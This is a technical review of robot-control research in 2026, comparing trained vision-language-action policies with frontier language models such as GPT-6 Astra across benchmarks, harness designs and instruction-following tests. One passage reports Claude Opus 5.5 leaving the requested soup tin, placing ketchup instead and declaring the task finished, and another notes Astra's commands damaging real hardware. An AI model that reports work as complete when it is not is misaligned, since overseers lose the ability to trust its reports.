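RT-2's developers reduced forgetting by mixing web data into the robot training. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and about two-thirds for PaLM-E. For the 55-billion-parameter model, success in unfamiliar situations rose from 52% with robot data alone to 63% with the mixture. (The figure for the same model is 62% in the comparison with RT-1 because Brohan and colleagues rounded the average differently.) Brohan and colleagues conclude that the mixture helps whatever the model's size, but their 5-billion-parameter model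 supports this only weakly, since its average rose from 42% to just 44%. Its success with the easier unseen objects rose from 24% to 60%, while its success against the harder unseen backgrounds fell from 50% to 29%.

Black and colleagues ran a similar test when they trained π0.5 without web data. On whole household tasks, such as clearing dishes into a sink, this version's performance did not differ to a statistically significant degree from that of the full model. It did significantly worse when a person named one object among several and the robot data included nothing from that object's category. The web data seem to have helped the robot find the right object but made little difference to how the robot handled it.

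Flow matching creates its own training problem, which Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence examined in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*. During training, software calculates gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and uses them to adjust the weights. A new action expert starts with random weights, so its early gradients are a poor guide for adjusting the backbone, the part of the network taken from the vision-language model. In π0's training, these gradients still flow into the backbone and alter it. In one of the team's examples, a person told the robot to put a spoon in a bin, but π0 grasped a piece of trash instead.

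When Driess and colleagues froze the backbone and trained only the action expert, the robot scored 0%. The features that a vision-language model learns from captions and questions do not contain what a robot needs to open a drawer or fold a shirt. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, 2026) likewise describes a persistent gap between what current vision-language models are trained for and what planning an action requires. The backbone therefore has to change, but it is difficult to change it without losing too much of what it has already learned.

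Driess and colleagues' solution, "knowledge insulation", gives the backbone and the action expert different training signals. The backbone learns to predict actions as FAST tokens and continues to train on captions and questions about images. The action expert learns by flow matching. It can use the backbone's features, but a "stop-gradient" operation blocks its gradients from reaching the backbone. This operation passes the features on unchanged but treats them as constants during learning. The action expert also can't attend to the action tokens during training, because it could otherwise copy the answer from them. Once the robot is working, only the action expert produces movements, and the model doesn't need to generate action tokens.

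The tests covered real robots that cleared tables, folded shirts and put objects into drawers, usually with ten attempts per task and model. Knowledge insulation gave the best results on the drawer task in an unfamiliar kitchen. On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar performance. On other tests the advantage was smaller or absent:

| Test | Knowledge insulation | π0 | Another VLA |
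|---|---|---|---|
| DROID, real tabletop tasks (average progress, 0 to 1) | 0.55 ± 0.09 | 0.49 ± 0.09 | π0-FAST: 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, simulated (success) | 98.0% | 96.8% | OpenVLA-OFT: 97.6% |
| LIBERO-10, longer simulated tasks (success) | 85.8% | 85.2% | OpenVLA-OFT: 94.5% |

The error ranges on DROID overlap. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions without flow matching, was clearly better on the longer simulated tasks. However, it scored lowest on real table clearing when Driess and colleagues retrained it on their own data.

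Blocking the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone and adding web data to the training mixture both help the robot follow instructions, and their benefits partly overlap. The robot followed instructions less well with neither, but in some tests it followed them well with web data and no gradient block. Web data were especially important for objects the robot had never handled. Driess and colleagues concede that their robots still sometimes ignore instructions, probably because the training scenes make the words unnecessary, a problem that blocking gradients cannot fix.

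All of this evidence for forgetting comes from robots' behaviour. A direct test would ask the model the same questions about pictures before and after robot training and compare its scores. The two kinds of test could give different results, since a model might still answer "Which of these is the colander?" correctly and then reach for the saucepan. The robot's behaviour matters more to its owner, but only the questions would show whether the model had lost the knowledge or the knowledge had just stopped influencing its actions.

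Other developers protect the model's visual features. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) combines features from the original visual encoder with features from a version that robot training has changed. It also has the model write actions as strings, which are closer to its normal output, and balances robot data with questions about images. The method has the same aim as knowledge insulation, but its focus on visual features raises the question of how much the language part contributes.

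### Does the language help, or only the vision?

A vision-language model gives a robot visual features that pick out edges, shapes and objects, along with knowledge from text, such as what a stove is for. Either could improve control. To separate their effects, an experiment would have to keep the visual training, the network's size and the robot data the same and remove only what the model had learned from text. Both versions would then recognize the plate and the stove equally well. If only the version with text training succeeded at "put the plate where you would boil an egg", the gain would have come from language.

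The experiments so far only partly separate the effect of language training from that of visual training. RT-2's rise from 9% to 42% came from adding visual and textual training together, so we can't tell which of them mattered. Brohan and colleagues also tested two policies, VC-1 and R3M, that started from visual features pretrained for robotics. In unfamiliar situations they succeeded in only 10% and 12% of trials, less often than RT-1, which didn't start from such features. Good visual features alone were evidently not enough in that set-up. But both policies were also much smaller than RT-2, and R3M's features came from videos of human activity, so language training was not the only difference between them and RT-2.

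Some of RT-2's instructions tested language more directly. "Move banana near the sum of two plus one" requires addition as well as visually recognising the digit 3, and "mueve la manzana al vaso verde" requires Spanish. On the colour and foreign-language instructions, the PaLI-X version succeeded 58% of the time and RT-1 28%. On instructions involving numbers, the PaLI-X version succeeded 25% of the time, the PaLM-E version 35% and RT-1 5%. Brohan and colleagues attribute PaLM-E's lead to its stronger training in mathematics, which would suggest that knowledge learned from text can improve robot control. However, there were only four such instructions with five attempts each, so the PaLM-E version succeeded seven times and the PaLI-X version five. The lead both versions had over RT-1, which succeeded once, is more convincing.

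π0 has a comparison of its own. Black and colleagues trained π0-small, which had no vision-language model behind it, and had a person guide both robots with step-by-step commands such as which object to pick up next. π0 followed the commands much more accurately and completed more of the task with them, while π0-small gained nothing overall. But π0-small has 470 million parameters and π0 has 3.3 billion. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove this difference, because a large model without pretraining tends to learn the demonstrations by heart.

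These results are good evidence that knowledge linking words to images helps a robot choose what to act on. The evidence that facts learned from text alone help is weaker, and rests mainly on a few dozen trials with sums and foreign languages in 2023. There is hardly any evidence of a benefit to the movement itself. RT-2 acquired no new motions from the web, π0.5 did about as well at whole household tasks without web data, and a policy with a frozen vision-language backbone could not do the drawer task at all.

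Design choices unrelated to language can also change the result. In *What Matters in Building Vision-Language-Action Models for Generalist Robots* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026), Li, Li and colleagues studied how to add actions to a vision-language model. They favoured combining a decoder-only backbone, which generates each token from the ones before it, with a separate part for continuous actions, and they also favoured further training on data from several kinds of robot. π0 and π0.5 both have a separate part for continuous actions. We can't learn much about the value of two VLAs' language models by comparing the VLAs if they differ in any of these respects.

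Some developers doubt that a robot policy should start from a vision-language model. In π0's tests on new tasks, the strongest rivals were policies trained from scratch on each task, not OpenVLA. The robotics company Generalist reports in *beyond world models* (2026) that about 99% of the parameters in its model GEN-1 started without pretrained weights, and argues that training from scratch always wins with enough data and computing power. The 5-billion-parameter RT-2 did far worse when trained from scratch, but its data came from one office kitchen. Both results could be right for their own amounts of data. To find out where a language model's advantage ends, someone would have to train the same network on steadily larger robot datasets, starting once from a vision-language model and once from random weights at each size.

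## Can a general-purpose language model control a robot without robot training?

A frontier model that controls a robot directly gets no training for that robot, unlike a VLA. In July 2026, these models almost never finished a simulated kitchen task. By October, the best ones finished more than 40% of a set of longer tasks from the same benchmark, and in other tests they beat several policies that had learned from thousands of demonstrations. They still fail at most tasks that need a tight fit, a change of grip or the right amount of pressure.

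### Where things stood in July 2026

Berman and colleagues gave the same language models several ways to control a robot. A model could set motor torques or gripper movements itself, write a Python program to do so, train a new policy by reinforcement learning, or command an existing one. The choice of interface mattered about as much as the choice of model. No model got the G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor. Several wrote programs that balanced the four-legged Go2 for nearly two seconds, and they could steer it through simple simulated courses when given a ready-made walking policy. On a real Go2, none completed a lap of the office corridors. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, detected the reflection of its target table in a glass door and sent the robot charging towards the glass.

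The arm tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household jobs. Under direct control, the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of their attempts at its 40 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate. Newer models generally got further into a task before they failed.

Much of the models' difficulty was in locating objects. Berman and colleagues tried several visual aids on ten of the tasks. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference, but a cursor helped every model. The cursor was a small red X that the model could move across the gripper camera's image to get the identity of the object under it and the distance to that point. It raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. The arm and the model's weights stayed the same, so a reliable distance to one chosen point helped the model more than a full depth map.

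In the team's harness with policy, the language model reviewed proposals from a VLA called MolmoAct. Every language model did far better this way than under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview fell further short of MolmoAct than the older Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did because it overrode too many good proposals. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, a few of the language models had some success, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The oldest Claude models accepted MolmoAct's proposals about as often on the new tasks as on the familiar ones, which suggests that they couldn't tell a good proposal from a bad one.

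### GPT-6 Astra against trained policies

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, ran it on all 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots with a public leaderboard. They did not fine-tune the model or put a learned policy between it and the robot. On each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of both grippers, then set a new target for one or both grippers. Software rejected impossible targets, planned a joint path for the others, and reported how far from the target the gripper had stopped. The model had up to 100 turns per attempt and 50 attempts per task.

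Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts. DM0.5, the best of the 40 trained policies on the leaderboard on 10 September, succeeded in 19.3%. The older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% through the same interface, so the interface alone can't explain Astra's score. The table gives success rates in per cent for each of RoboDojo's five categories.

| Category | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
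| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 0.0 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 1.7 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Average | 22.5 | 19.3 | 0.9 |

Astra's first place depends on the open-ended category. Across the other four, DM0.5 averages 23.7% and Astra 20.4%. The gaps are larger on single tasks. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no trained policy got above 5%. It built a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy. In one recorded failure, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. In a Mahjong task, it could pick out the matching tile but never completed the move, while the best policy did so in 90% of attempts.

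In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, a second group, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), measured 26.9% for Astra on RoboDojo with their own interface, so the result doesn't depend on one particular harness. They measured 76.0% on another benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0. Astra's success fell to 11.1% on a set of tasks they built to be easy to understand but to require exact alignment and combined turning and sliding.

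*Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with eight policies on 26 simulated home, shop and factory tasks for a two-armed robot on wheels. The eight policies had trained on 6,600 demonstrations of those same tasks. Under direct control, Astra came third with 46.7%, behind the WAMs OpenWAM-α (55.3%) and InternW0-Δ (49.2%) and ahead of π0.5 (41.4%).

The next table gives success rates as percentages, with the number of tasks in brackets. In the last two columns, Astra could also delegate movements to a trained policy.

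| Tasks | π0.5 alone | InternW0-Δ alone | Direct control | Harness with π0.5 | Harness with InternW0-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (26) | 41.4 | 49.2 | 46.7 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Short (11) | 52.3 | 59.1 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 77.3 |
| Long (15) | 33.4 | 42.0 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| Low precision (14) | 49.6 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| Medium precision (8) | 39.0 | 49.2 | 40.2 | 47.9 | 56.5 |
| High precision (4) | 17.5 | 16.3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
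| Mobile (19) | 45.9 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 61.0 | 64.3 |
| Tabletop (7) | 29.3 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 31.4 | 33.6 |

On short tasks, direct control beat even OpenWAM-α, which reached 65.9%. Most of these tasks mainly require finding an object, carrying it somewhere and putting it down. OpenWAM-α was well ahead of direct control on long tasks, with 47.6%, and on high-precision tasks, with 32.5%. Ten of the eleven short tasks are mobile and all four high-precision tasks are on a tabletop, so the gap between mobile and tabletop tasks is weaker evidence about the effect of driving than it seems.

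On the precise tasks, Astra failed near the end. Every failed attempt to put a peg in a hole or tighten a nut still earned half marks for bringing the part to the right place. Yao and colleagues attribute the failures on long tasks to late feedback. Astra received new images only after a command had finished, so if an object slipped early in a command, it couldn't respond until the end. A typical command ran for 48 simulation steps, while InternW0-Δ replans every 10 steps and π0.5 every 30. In a task with three detergent bottles, Astra tipped over or dropped a bottle in 19 of 20 attempts and often used up its remaining time picking bottles up again.

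Astra did better than the policies on a request they had not been trained for. Yao and colleagues asked for a bookmark and then a pen to be placed on the same open book. The training data included placing a bookmark on a book, but never a pen. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts without being shown an example, while π0.5 and OpenWAM-α failed in all ten of theirs.

The LIBERO benchmark provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) tested six frontier models in October on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks. Astra reached 44% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 43%, while Anthropic's best result in July was 5.5%. However, Anthropic used different tasks and a different way of giving commands, and Espinola and colleagues also included eight general tips on handling objects in the prompt, so nobody can say how much of the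 rise came from better models and how much from a better interface. Trained VLAs still do far better on these tasks, scoring 85% to 95% in the tests that Driess and colleagues reported.

### How much depends on the harness

The effect of the interface is easier to see when the model stays the same. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on 20 simulated tabletop tasks from the RoboLab benchmark, changing one feature of the harness at a time and keeping whatever worked best. Each row of the table adds to the one above it.

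| Harness | Success |
|---|---|
| Gripper targets, each command lasting 15 frames | 43.3% |
| Each command lasting 8 frames | 58.3% |
| Highest reasoning effort | 65.0% |
| Images of 640 × 360 pixels instead of 224 × 126 | 83.3% |
| Several actions allowed in one reply | 90.0% |
| Astra corrects movements proposed by a VLA | 96.7% |

The length of a command mattered because Astra set much the same target however long the arm had to get there. With 30 frames the arm moved too slowly to finish in time, and with 4 it often stopped short. Removing the wrist camera cut success from 65% to 30%. Advice from the researchers didn't help. Success was 61.7% with a separate planning step and 60.0% with a list of reminders drawn from earlier failures. Each figure comes from 60 attempts, so a gap of five points is only three attempts and could easily be luck, but the rise from 43.3% to 90.0% is too large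 for that.

The finished system succeeded 83.3% of the time on the full set of 120 RoboLab tasks. SenseNova-RoboRSI, another system built on Astra, succeeded 57.1% of the time, the best trained policy 42.9% and π0.5 28.0%. Wu and colleagues had tuned their harness on 20 of these tasks, which could have raised the score slightly. If the system again got 96.7% on those 20, it would have averaged about 81% on the other 100. The finished system also uses proposals from a VLA, so its score doesn't measure direct control alone. The comparison leaves out AMP1, a newer system with strong reported results, because it relies on a separate depth estimator.

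Wu and colleagues also tested whether Astra has learned how arms move, or whether it is good at judging where things are and software does the rest. To do this, they took away the software's share of the work. Astra succeeded in 43.3% of attempts when it had to give joint angles but could use inverse kinematics to compute them, and in 20.0% when it had to produce the angles unaided. It succeeded in 58.3% when it named one target and software filled in the path, and in 40.0% when it had to give a position for each of eight frames.

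Astra then estimated the positions of objects without moving anything. Its average error fell from 14.1 centimetres at medium reasoning effort to 9.1 at the highest, and it also fell as the images got sharper. Success on the tasks had risen in much the same way. In failed grasps, the gripper missed its target by 11.0 centimetres on average, close to the error in the estimates.

These results favour the second explanation and fit Anthropic's finding that a cursor for measuring distance multiplied success, but they don't prove it. Wu and colleagues concede that Astra may encode more about movement than it can express in long strings of numbers, and the position test used only 20 tasks. An average error of nine centimetres would also make most first grasps miss, so if Astra still finishes most of the tasks, it must make many corrections along the way.

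Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRoboCritic*, collected Astra's runs on 12 benchmarks and judged each action separately. Astra had to state a purpose with every command, such as gripping the eraser, and a critic then compared images from before and after the action to decide whether it had achieved that purpose. Half of the successful attempts contained at least one failed action that Astra later corrected. Astra recovered from 58% of all failed actions before the attempt ended. Failed grasps were the most common problem overall, but poor alignment was the main one in tasks with tight tolerances. Astra recovered from poor alignment less often than from failed grasps.

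Astra was also the critic, although its verdicts agreed closely with human labels on 400 actions. Du and colleagues report that only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, but they judged this against the purpose Astra had stated. If a model misreads the request, states that it will pick up the ketchup and does so, the action still counts as a success. Espinola and colleagues show a similar case, in which Claude Opus 5.5 put a ketchup bottle in the basket, left the requested tin of soup on the table and declared the task finished.

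### Calling a policy or correcting it

A trained policy handles fast movements guided by contact better than a language model controlling the robot directly, so it makes sense to combine them. Researchers have tried two ways. In one, the language model decides when to hand control to the policy and for how long. In the other, the policy proposes every movement and the language model reviews it.

Yao and colleagues used the handover method on EBench. Astra could let the policy run for up to 300 simulation steps, about ten seconds, before taking over again. Overall success rose from 46.7% to 53.0% with π0.5 and to 56.0% with InternW0-Δ, just above the best policy's 55.3%. The largest gains came on tasks where two arms had to work together. Astra put a pair of glasses into its case in 20% of attempts when working alone and in at least 80% with either policy.

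Handing over also created new failures. Astra gave the policy about two-thirds of all steps, including on tasks that the policy rarely completed by itself. It couldn't tell the policy what to do next, because the policy always ran on the original instruction. When Astra took control back, it often moved one arm without telling the other to keep holding its object, and a lost grip or some other disruption followed within two commands in nearly a fifth of those cases. On one long shop task, InternW0-Δ succeeded in 60% of attempts alone and 5% with Astra in charge. If Astra had simply used whichever of the two was better at each task, direct control or InternW0-Δ, EBench's per-task results imply about 61% overall. (That figure is slightly generous, since it picks each winner after the fact.)

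In Wu and colleagues' 20 tasks, Astra alone succeeded in 90.0% of attempts. When it could choose at each step whether to act or call a vision-language-action model (VLA), success fell to 58.3%, because it passed most of the work to the VLA even when the VLA was unreliable. When Astra instead reviewed the VLA's proposals, success was 96.7%. A likely reason for the difference is that a bad proposal does little harm if the language model checks it before the arm moves.

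The Galbot Team, from a Chinese robotics company, tested the review method more widely in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra succeeded in 26% of attempts alone and in 48% when it reviewed proposals from π0.5, leaving 86% of the movement to π0.5. On ten RoboLab tasks, Astra succeeded in 98% of attempts alone and in 92% with π0.5. The version of π0.5 used for RoboDojo had trained on RoboDojo's tasks. RoboLab supplies no training data for its tasks, and π0.5 alone succeeded in only 36% of attempts on them.

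On RoboLab, reviewing a VLA gave Wu and colleagues four more successes in 60 attempts and the Galbot Team three fewer in 50, so neither result shows a clear effect. The RoboDojo gain is much larger, which suggests that a policy is useful when it has trained for the task. This also helps to explain why the handover method worked better on EBench, where both policies had trained on the tasks, than in Wu and colleagues' experiment. It may also explain Anthropic's July result, because MolmoAct was already good at LIBERO's familiar tasks, leaving a supervisor little room to improve its results and many chances to make them worse.

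Neither method has solved precise contact. With either policy, the harness scored lower on EBench's high-precision tasks than that policy did alone.

### How fair are the comparisons?

Astra had no robot training, but it did have help with each task. In EBench, the controlling copy of Astra received 10 to 18 images from one recorded demonstration and a description of the steps, with the recorded positions and actions attached. A second copy of Astra had studied the demonstration, chosen the images and written the description. On one two-armed task, the description raised successes from 1 in 20 to 13 in 20, because it showed how to divide the work between the arms. On a gear-fitting task it made no difference, with 3 successes in 20 either way. In RoboDojo, Astra received a written account of each task and how it is scored, which Zhang and colleagues had not given to the trained policies.

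A demonstration doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues added one from a different layout of the same RoboDojo task, Astra's success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% with images and to 12.9% with a text description. Astra may have copied positions from the demonstration that didn't apply to the new layout, though the experiment can't show this.

The language models also had more time than a working robot would. Yao and colleagues set no limit on thinking time or on the number of calls, and the simulation paused while the model composed its reply. The policies, however, often had an advantage in training. They had thousands of demonstrations of the test tasks on EBench, where the best of them beat direct control, but none on RoboLab, where Astra was far ahead. The EBench results are more relevant to someone who wants one job done all day and can afford to record demonstrations, while the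 RoboLab results are more relevant to someone who can't predict the job.

"No robot training" here means only that the testers didn't fine-tune Astra. Their experiments can't show whether OpenAI's training data included recordings of robots.

### Results from real robots

Zhang and colleagues began testing Astra on a real robot but stopped after its commands damaged hardware, though no one was hurt. Wu and colleagues ran four tasks five times each on a real Franka arm, and 15 of the 20 attempts succeeded. Their system stacked blocks and packed fruit every time, arranged flowers three times and washed dishes twice. Dishwashing required locating a small tap switch precisely. Zhou and colleagues report 40% success across their real-robot tasks. Their system picked and placed objects reliably but failed completely on some tasks with tighter constraints.

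Most of the other evidence comes from simulation, which could make tasks easier or harder than they really are. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) checked this by building 16 household tasks both in the real world and in a simulator adjusted to match. They sorted the tasks by the kind of contact each needs and gave Astra three attempts at each task in both settings.

| What the task needs | Example | Real | Simulated |
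|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable grip and correct alignment | Hanging a hat on a rack | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Controlled force through one steady contact | Pulling a drawer out and pushing it back | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Controlled force while changing contact | Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Turning a cap fully takes more than one turn of the wrist, so the gripper has to let go, grip again and keep turning without undoing its progress. Astra sometimes turned a cap or moved a drawer without finishing the task. The number of successes was the same in simulation and the real world for ten of the 16 tasks, and differed by one for the other six. Three attempts per task is a small sample, but the results don't suggest that simulation overstated Astra's ability. Yu and colleagues had calibrated their simulator against the real objects, and a less carefully calibrated one might match real results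 less closely.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest comparison on real robot arms. Nine frontier models controlled the same two-armed robot. Each model had 20 attempts at each of six RoboDojo tasks, with a limit of 40 actions per attempt. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest mean score, 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.1 percentage points behind. These scores include credit for partial progress, which Astra awarded from video of the attempts. Full completion was fairly rare, except in stacking bowls, which the five strongest models completed in at least 70% of attempts and the other four in at most 25%. No model managed to stand up two bottles, and only six of the 180 attempts at that task got a single bottle upright.

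Weak models wasted many of their 40 actions. Two of them closed the gripper on nothing in about 60% of their grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With the bowls, the gripper gave the same reading whether it was holding the thin rim or nothing. Strong models checked their grip by lifting, but weak ones often took the reading to mean they had missed, let go of a bowl they were holding and tried again.

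A larger budget would probably raise the scores. Leet and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Jia and colleagues let Astra write and run programs as well as command similar arms directly. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups, including assembly and towel folding, but took tens of minutes.

### Does the bitter lesson apply to robots?

The title of Leet and colleagues' paper refers to a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods relying on general learning and ever more computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. Leet and colleagues suggest that robotics may be next. General-purpose models can already control real arms, they usually choose a sensible next step, and most of them fail because they run out of actions or make one mistake that they can't undo.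 From July to October 2026, the best score on the six tasks doubled about every 54 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36 to 60 days. If that continued, models not built for robots could catch up with specialised policies.

The trend is the weakest part of this argument. It covers four months and six tasks, and because the score can't exceed 100%, it can double only once more, from 48.4% to about 97%. The average can also rise while one task never improves, as happened with standing up the bottles.

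A better objection is that the remaining failures differ in kind from the ones that have gone away. Models got better at finding objects and noticing mistakes, which depend on seeing and reasoning. Unscrewing a cap or seating a peg depends on forces that cameras barely show and on corrections made while the hand is moving. Astra finished none of Yu and colleagues' hardest tasks, real or simulated. In the Galbot Team's tests with five-fingered hands, Astra alone had a mean score of 17 out of 100, compared with 44 for π0.5 and 62 for the two together. When Astra had to plan the body movements of a walking robot, it reached the goal in none of its five attempts at an obstacle course. More time to think would not obviously fix these failures.

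The bitter lesson doesn't clearly favour language models either. Generalist, which trains its robot policies almost from scratch on large amounts of robot data, is also betting on general learning and computing power, but it disagrees with Leet and colleagues about which data will matter. Direct control still relies on knowledge that engineers built in. When Wu and colleagues removed inverse kinematics, Astra's success rate fell by more than half.

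These objections describe what models could not do in the autumn of 2026, which is a poor guide to what they will do next. Someone who judged direct control by GPT-5.5's 0.9% on RoboDojo would have been badly wrong about Astra. But so far models have improved much more at picking things up and putting them down than at precise contact, and adding a trained policy has not closed that gap. The bitter-lesson argument would be much stronger if a new model could unscrew the cap with the same harness.

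## How reliably do robots follow instructions in ordinary language?

Following an everyday request takes at least four abilities, and a robot can have some without the others. For example, a robot that grips objects steadily can still fetch the wrong one.

To follow an instruction, a robot has to recognise the named object, such as a colander among saucepans. It also has to heed the exact wording, because "put the plate on the stove" and "put the plate by the stove" differ by one word. Some requests are ambiguous. If there are two glasses on the table, the robot needs a gesture, an earlier remark or the answer to a question to know which one "bring me that glass" means. A request may also combine known skills in an order that nobody demonstrated. A robot might have learned to wipe a counter and to put things in a drawer as separate jobs before someone asks it to wipe the counter and then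 put the sponge away.

A success rate measures these abilities and the robot's gripping skill together. A policy can even get a high success rate without using the instruction.

### High scores without reading the instruction

If each training scene goes with only one task, as in the earlier example of the plate that always ends up on the stove, the image alone predicts the action. For every example in the training data,

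p(action | image, instruction) = p(action | image)

If the scene determines the task, a network that ignores the instruction has the same training error as one that uses it. *LangForce* (2026) describes this risk with the conditional entropy H(instruction | image), which measures how uncertain the instruction is once the scene is known. The entropy is zero when the scene determines the task. If ten tasks are equally likely in one scene, it is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which a policy has to get from the words.

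The LIBERO benchmark includes some tasks that require the instruction and some that don't. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks with different goals share one scene. In LIBERO-Spatial, all ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start, so the instruction adds nothing that the image doesn't show. Many VLAs average above 95% on LIBERO, but that score doesn't show whether they use the instructions.

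*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this by replacing every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The table shows how often π0 still completed the benchmark's intended task, with and without Residual Affordance Steering, one of the paper's remedies.

| Tasks | π0 | π0 with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 43.4% | 96.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 30.2% | 69.4% |
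| LIBERO-Spatial | 29.2% | 79.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 2.2% | 5.4% |

A policy that chose one of LIBERO-Goal's ten goals at random and always completed it would score about 10%, so π0 did badly when it needed the instruction to identify the goal. Elsewhere it often succeeded without the instruction. The instruction in this test no longer named a task, so the remedy's gains came from the policy getting better at doing what the scene suggested rather than at following instructions.

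Policies differ in how much they depend on the instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a study of 21,350 attempts, made the instructions unreadable for OpenVLA-OFT, which still succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts on LIBERO-Object and 61% to 64% on LIBERO-Spatial. π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object fell to between 62% and 72%, so it was using the instruction even where it could have succeeded without it.

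Removing an instruction shows whether a policy needs it, but not whether the policy would follow a different one. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) therefore introduced LIBERO-CF, which keeps a familiar scene but requests another task that is possible there. The paper reports that vision-language-action models (VLAs) often repeat the behaviour they learned for that scene instead.

Two earlier benchmarks had pointed to this problem. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied seven things, including the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes, for example to the camera or the starting position, cut success from 95% to below 30%, but changes of wording made little difference. A policy that never reads the instruction will pass any test of rewording, so this result does not show that the models understood language.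 In further experiments, Fei and colleagues found that the models tended to ignore instructions completely.

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark varies the objects, their positions, the wording of instructions and the task. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes its standard protocol as 200 attempts for each combination of task set and type of change. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90% on the original LIBERO benchmark mostly reflect memorised links between scenes and movements. Changing the task is the most informative test of instruction-following, since a policy can't pass it by ignoring the words.

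Policies can also rely too much on the words of an instruction. If the soup tin stays in about the same place throughout training, a policy can link the word "soup" to that place and still reach there after someone moves the tin. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026) argues that these instruction shortcuts can override a VLA's visual input, and its tests include LIBERO-PRO's position changes.

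The tests now cover WAMs as well. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) gave two VLAs and two WAMs the original instruction, the same instruction with a different noun, or a random sentence. The robot and the scene started in the same state each time, so only the words differed. As its title suggests, the paper argues that these policies encode the instruction but that it does not control their actions.

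A frontier model that plans the work does much better on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write short programs that could call movement functions and π0.5. It succeeded in 94% of 200 attempts, and in 80.5% without π0.5. Astra had operating guides and could check the benchmark's own success signal, neither of which a VLA normally gets, so its results can't be compared directly with a VLA's. They do show that a robot arm can do the changed tasks.

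### RoboDojo's language-specified tasks

Two RoboDojo tasks each have a version in which the user's words set the goal and a version in which they don't. Zhang and colleagues reported Astra's results on these tasks for direct control, and Si and colleagues reported them for a system in which Astra wrote programs. Each result is a percentage based on 50 attempts.

| Task | Direct control | Writing programs |
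|---|---|---|
| Stack three blocks | 86 | 100 |
| Stack three blocks in a stated order of colours | 40 | 100 |
| Sort objects into three baskets | 56 | 98 |
| Sort objects into three stated baskets | 30 | 92 |

Under direct control, adding a spoken goal seems to cut Astra's success roughly in half, but the paired tasks differ in more than language. According to the task descriptions in *RoboDojo* (2026), the plain sorting task accepts any basket for any category, and the plain stacking task sets no order. The language versions accept only one arrangement, which makes them harder even for a robot that understands the request perfectly. It can no longer start with the block that is easiest to reach, and it may have to carry an object to the far basket.

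Other differences matter less or make the plain version harder. Half of the plain stacking attempts use randomised rooms and tables. Both stacking tasks also require the robot to return its arms to their starting position; *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) confirms this for the plain one in its success criteria. The instruction to stack the blocks "in the order of" three colours, quoted in *PhysEvo* (2026), is slightly ambiguous because it does not specify whether the first colour goes at the bottom.

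Astra clearly used the instruction much of the time. Three blocks can be stacked in six orders. If Astra had ignored the colours and stacked the blocks in a random order, as reliably as before, it would have succeeded in about 86 / 6 = 14% of attempts, but it succeeded in 40%. For sorting, the same calculation gives 9%, and Astra succeeded in 30%.

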